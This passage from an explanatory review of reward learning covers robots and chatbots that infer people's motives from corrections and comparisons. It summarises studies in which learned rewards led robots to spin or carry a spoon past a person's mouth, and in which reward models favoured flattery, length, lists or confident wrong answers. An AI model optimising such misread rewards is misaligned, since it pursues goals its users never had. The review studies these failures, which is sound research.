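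Hwang and colleagues tested this with only one relevant feature at a time, because vague instructions about several would have sounded unnatural. If a person can want more of a feature, want less of it or not care about it, five features allow 242 preferences and eight allow 6,560. Nobody has shown that a language model can identify the right one from a curved path and two words of explanation.

Clarifying a correction also reveals nothing about features the person never corrected, such as the distance to other cars in the driving simulations by Abi Nader and colleagues. ASQ might have done better there, because it searches for features that the evidence doesn't cover.

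Researchers are also training chatbots to ask when they are unsure. *SpeakRL* (2025) treats the choice of when to ask as an open problem in reward design, and uses a second language model to judge the questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for its final answer and for how informative each question was, with a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests. The simulated user in this training is given the true intent, which makes informative questions easy to identify but gives the model no practice with users who haven't made up their minds.

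### Can people report their motives accurately?

Psychologists have long suspected that people invent reasons for their choices afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this with choices about as crowded as the ones a robot might face. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had put on each. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices:

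| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used only one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

This is much better than experts expected. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Participants also did better than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy, so they weren't just inferring their motives from their own behaviour.

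Individual reports varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A robot that asks one person one question therefore can't easily tell how far to trust the answer.

Participants had also been told to watch how they made their choices, and they had 100 choices to reflect on. A person who has just pushed a robot arm has neither advantage. Even an accurate report of a choice can miss what the person wants. Someone who never looked at the traffic near each home could truthfully report giving it no weight, and then regret moving next to a motorway. To recover that preference, a robot would have to ask what they would want if they had looked, which is closer to what ASQ does.

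### Motives the robot has no word for

A robot that asks only about a fixed list of features can't discover a motive that isn't on the list. If it doesn't track the distance between the cup and the person's clothes, it will never ask about that distance. Bobu and colleagues' robot looks for corrections that its known features explain badly, using the estimate of wasted effort described under the third explanation. When it finds one, it asks the person to teach it a new feature with traces.

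Twelve people with technical backgrounds tried the teaching step in a simulator, giving ten traces for each feature. The features they taught were much closer to the ones experts taught than to random ones. In the researchers' own tests on a real robot arm, four traces were enough for a simple feature, distance from a laptop, while a feature that covered passing between two objects needed many more.

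The researchers assume that a person who has just made a correction knows what they were correcting, which seems reasonable for the coffee and the clothes. But the robot has to notice the gap before it can ask, and noticing it gets harder as the robot's list of features grows. The new feature can also be confounded from the start, as the cup beside the laptop showed. Letting people answer in their own words might help here, if the robot can add what they mention to its list.

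### When there is no motive to recover

A question can also create a preference instead of recovering one. The user who asked for emails of at most 120 words later asked for an explanation of every figure. If the assistant asks which matters more, the user may well choose brevity on the spot. That settles the next email, so the question is worth asking. But it doesn't show that the user made the earlier edits for brevity, and a learner that reinterpreted those edits in light of the answer could add a motive that was never there.

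Asking the laptop's owner and the colleague what they meant would at least give the robot two clear estimates instead of one confused one, as long as it recorded who gave each answer. It could then distinguish a disagreement between two people from noisy corrections by one. Someone would still have to decide where the cup should go. None of the studies above had two people with opposing aims correct the same robot, so only argument supports this limit on asking so far.

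### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could learn the true motive behind each correction by privately paying people to pursue particular aims. Participants would correct a robot arm that tracks four or eight features. Some would earn money for only one feature, and others for half of the features. After each correction, the robot would ask a third of the participants about the feature its own method had picked out, which would sometimes be the wrong one, and another third about a feature chosen at random. The rest would spend the same time making another correction. The researchers would then test how well the learned weights predicted each person's choices in new scenes, with and without giving the learner the robot's questions.

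If people's motives are merely confounded or overlooked, the robot's questions should work better than the extra corrections with eight features as well as with four. Questions about unrewarded features should leave their weights near zero. If asking works when one feature is rewarded but fails when four are, the obstacle is the number of motives rather than the number of features.

Some participants should work in pairs with opposite aims. Asking each person what a correction meant will probably improve the robot's predictions for that person, but no single set of weights is likely to predict both people. A last group should act on their own preferences, including some that conflict, and answer the same questions again a week later. If their answers change, the first round probably didn't recover a settled motive.

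## When does a misread motive lead to bad behaviour?

If nobody asks what a correction meant, or the answers don't help, the robot may act on a motive the person never had. Often this does no harm. For example, if the person wants to protect a laptop near the table edge but the robot infers that they want it to avoid the edge, avoiding the edge still protects the laptop.

### What a later use can tolerate

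Whether a mistake matters depends on what the robot has to decide next. Consider again the three people who each cared about only one thing: the laptop, the edge or a longer route. Their weights fitted the same push equally well, so suppose that the real person cares only about the laptop. With invented numbers, this is how strongly each set of weights favours the second option in three later choices:

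| Choice | Laptop only | Edge only | Longer route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original path, or the pushed path | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Laptop now in the middle: over it, or around it | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pushed path, or the same path with an extra loop | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the first choice, any of the three motives leads to acceptable behaviour. In the second, a robot with the edge weight carries coffee over the laptop. In the third, a robot that values long routes adds a loop even though nobody has moved anything. The robot plans by searching for the highest reward, and this search can find behaviour very different from anything the person showed it.

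Skalse and colleagues turned this into a general test. Let $f(R)$ be the feedback that a reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best path. If $R^*$ is the true reward, the feedback is good enough when, for every reward $R'$,

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

So every reward that fits the feedback must give the right answer in the later use, even if the rewards differ in other ways. In the coffee example, the push meets this condition for the first choice but not for the other two.

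They then worked out what many kinds of feedback leave undetermined. If the environment stays the same and the robot only has to find the best behaviour, most kinds are enough, because unlimited feedback of almost any kind determines at least which action is best in each situation. One push provides far less information, so this result is reassuring only about feedback that covers everything the robot might do.

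Comparisons by a person who never makes mistakes are an exception. They might show that the person likes the cup best on the tray, then on the windowsill, then on the floor. But suppose the robot can either leave the cup on the windowsill or try to move it to the tray, with a 40% chance of dropping it. The right choice depends on how much better the tray is, and a ranking doesn't contain that.

Combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity about a person's preferences, provided each reveals something the other doesn't. In a fixed environment, though, most kinds leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several environments.

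### When the environment changes

The guarantee no longer holds if the robot learns in one environment and works in another. Suppose carrying a cup across a rug spills the coffee one time in ten. A person who values a safe delivery at 1 and a spill at −4 gets 0.5 on average. Someone who values a safe delivery at 0 and a spill at 5 also gets 0.5, and would behave the same way. If a thicker rug makes the robot spill half the time, the first person's average falls to −1.5 and the second's rises to 2.5.

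Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to any action whose results become more or less likely. A reward that fits all the old demonstrations can give the action any average value in the new environment. But the proof allows rewards of any size. If the chance of a spill rose only from 10% to 11%, the average could fall from 0.5 to −10 only if the learned reward's values for a spill and a safe delivery differed by more than 1,000. Limiting the size of rewards therefore limits the damage from small changes in probability. Asking the person to compare a spill with a safe delivery directly would avoid the problem.

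Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related result for rewards that depend only on the situation and the action. For the entropy-regularised expert, every reward that fits the expert's behaviour will also produce the right behaviour in new conditions only when each of those rewards equals the true one plus a constant. The new conditions are all slightly different dynamics and all possible constraint limits, including no limits at all.

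Potential shaping shows why the requirement is so strict. In the earlier example, moving the cup from the middle of the table to the tray earned a bonus of 3, and moving it back lost 3. If the learner attaches this bonus to the action of sliding the cup, it cancels out only when the slide works. Once the table gets sticky and some slides leave the cup where it was, the robot gains 3 for each failed slide, with no later loss to cancel it. Active constraints add further errors, which appear when somebody changes the limits.

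If the learner allows any reward function, shaping alone rules out this kind of transfer whenever there is more than one state. A restricted set of features can make transfer possible if it meets the rank condition described under the first explanation. The theorem also requires transfer to hold for every small change in the dynamics and every limit, whereas a robot that will face only one particular change may need much less.

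### What happened when the limits were lifted

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a simulated grid of 36 squares, with four possible actions. Each move had a 10% chance of ending in a random neighbouring square. Two squares gave a reward of 0.5 and the rest gave none. The expert could spend at most 2% of the time in each of two restricted areas.

They compared learners that knew about the restrictions with learners that ignored them. Some could give a separate reward only to the 20 squares around the border, which satisfied the rank condition, while others could do so for all 36, which didn't. All of them saw the expert's exact behaviour. The figures show how far each learner's policy fell short of the best one, by the expert's own standard:

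| Learner | Limits in place | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the limits, 20 squares | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knew the limits, 36 squares | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignored the limits, 20 squares | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored the limits, 36 squares | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Of the two learners that ignored the limits, the one with 36 squares did ten times better than the other while the limits were in place, but twice as badly once they were gone. It was flexible enough to represent the restrictions as dislikes, so it imitated the expert well despite misreading the expert's preferences. A designer who chose between the two by how well they matched the expert would have picked the one that did worse once the limits were gone.

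The second row is more encouraging because that learner lost very little, even though it failed the rank condition and had no guarantee. This was a single small grid, but it shows that an unidentified reward can still be nearly good enough.

### High accuracy and useless behaviour

The robot that adds loops to its route goes wrong without any change to its environment. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same kind of failure in three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known reward, trained a neural network to predict them, and then trained a robot on the network's reward:

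| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failed behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so poor training of the robots can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement had coincided slightly more often with high reward in the comparisons, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front. The network learned that moving further in that direction was good, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head.

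Tien and colleagues then varied the number of distractor features in the network's input. These features, joint angles and speeds, had no effect on the true reward for reaching the target. The robot's performance fell almost linearly as distractors were added, which is good evidence that extra features do harm even when they are irrelevant. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the network had misread a feature that did affect the true reward.

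They also made the simulated person less reliable in four ways: choosing noisily, giving slightly less weight to earlier moments, skipping pairs in which both options were bad, and giving the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robots did much worse, although accuracy stayed high. In theory, noise reveals how strong a preference is, but only with unlimited comparisons. Tens of thousands evidently weren't enough here.

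Hiding a relevant feature was worse still. When the network's input omitted the food on the spoon, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that input, so the missing information was needed only to infer the goal.

Later work has reduced this problem but not removed it. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In one, the key the robot had to fetch was usually yellow in training but could be any colour in the test. Their method chooses informative examples and ranks them all in one list. It raised the average score on a task with lava from 8.70 to 17.65, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. With only five runs per task, the evidence is fairly weak. On the simplest task, choosing informative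 pairs without building the full list did worse than ordinary training.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding people's stated reasons to their comparisons significantly reduced the confusion.

### Do chatbots' reward models learn the wrong attribute?

Recent tests of language models have found the same fault as the coffee robot's. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out from five foods. In training, four of the five always came from one category, such as fruit. The model apparently learned "not fruit" instead of "different from the others". Both rules gave the right answer in training, but on new categories the model often did no better than guessing.

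Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five attributes that people might not want in an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one attribute at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs of answers. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

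This may have come from the training data, where annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. They may have liked the list itself or the better organisation that often came with it, and their choices don't show which. Across the rewritten answers, the exaggerated attributes correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

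In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favoured short answers so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise judge correctly, they favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

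The reward models in these two studies are all open and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how common the fault is in companies' private reward models.

### Fixing one attribute can expose another

A bias in a reward model matters most if it changes what a chatbot learns to do. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with one of the same reward models and subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, neither accuracy nor confidence changed. A likely reason is that dropping words such as "probably" shortens an answer, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

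Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting language model and look identical on the fixed set. After training, one is a clean success, one succeeds but makes another bias worse, one replaces the bias with another and gains nothing, and one overcorrects.

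The remedy is to test the corrected reward by briefly training a model on it, or by having a model write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and then examining the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 earlier works they surveyed reported enough to show that a fix had worked. Their check covers only the attributes the developer thinks to measure, and it compares averages, so it would not detect a model that became overconfident with some users and timid with others.

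### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test for a misread motive is to change one thing and see whether the robot responds as the person would. If someone moves only the laptop to the middle of the table, a robot that learned to avoid the edge rather than the laptop will still avoid the edge on its next trip. FERRET uses such edits to teach robots, and they work equally well as a test.

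Changing only one feature of a text is difficult, because rewriting an answer to add jargon may also make it longer or stiffer. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer a second time to remove the jargon, and compared the two rewrites, since both had been through the same process. They also needed human judges to see how far the reward models' preferences differed from people's. The models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists nearly as much, so the bias was smaller than it would appear from that figure alone.

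*DynaCF* (2026) rejects an edited answer if it shares too few words with the original or, in subjects such as mathematics, if any number has changed. When no edit passes, the method assumes the original answer is free of shortcuts and gives it full weight in training, which is practical but leaves that answer untested.

The test can also miss attributes that nobody thought to change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find these by generating possible explanations for a reward model's scores and checking them with edits. It identified six likely biases from 50 pairs of answers, and these were more specific than "length" or "confidence". Even a thorough list may not apply to new data, because the attributes that matter vary between datasets, as *BiasReducer* (2026) notes.

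### Removing a constraint

Lifting a limit tests whether the learner has mistaken a rule for a preference. If the building manager suspends the cap on the window route for a week, the person will use that route more often, but a robot that didn't account for the cap when it learned the person's preferences won't.

The designer has to know what the person would do without the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour knew this because they had written the expert's reward themselves. In an office, somebody would have to remove the limit and watch the person choose again. That may be easy when the limit concerns a corridor, but not when it keeps people from getting hurt. A simulation would be safer, but its dynamics will differ slightly from the real ones, so a reward that passes in simulation can still fail in reality.

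Removing one limit also reveals nothing about the others, and a designer can't remove a rule they don't know about. If a second rule still keeps the person away from the windows, their behaviour won't change when the cap is removed, and the robot will pass the test despite having the wrong reward.

### Comparing rewards that fit equally well

A designer can also train several reward models on the same feedback and look for cases where their outputs differ, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. In the coffee example, the robot could keep all three sets of weights from the first table, find that they give different results when the laptop is in the middle, and ask the person about that case before it comes up.

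In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 language reward models for each task and model size, differing only in the random numbers used in their two stages of training. Their accuracy on familiar data varied by about a percentage point or less. But when two models whose first stages used different random numbers each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

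Models that shared the first stage agreed more, including on answers that the other models scored poorly. This is a drawback for versions of the test that use fewer resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, trains ten small scoring layers on top of one shared language model, which saves a lot of storage but probably hides some of the disagreement.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that the reward is right, because models trained on the same feedback can all make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several models prevented some bad answers, but not the wordy summaries and formulaic replies that every model scored highly. The coffee robot would have the same trouble with a person who pushed the cup away to protect their clothes. None of its three sets of weights includes the distance to the clothes, so all three could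 agree on a path that spills coffee on them.
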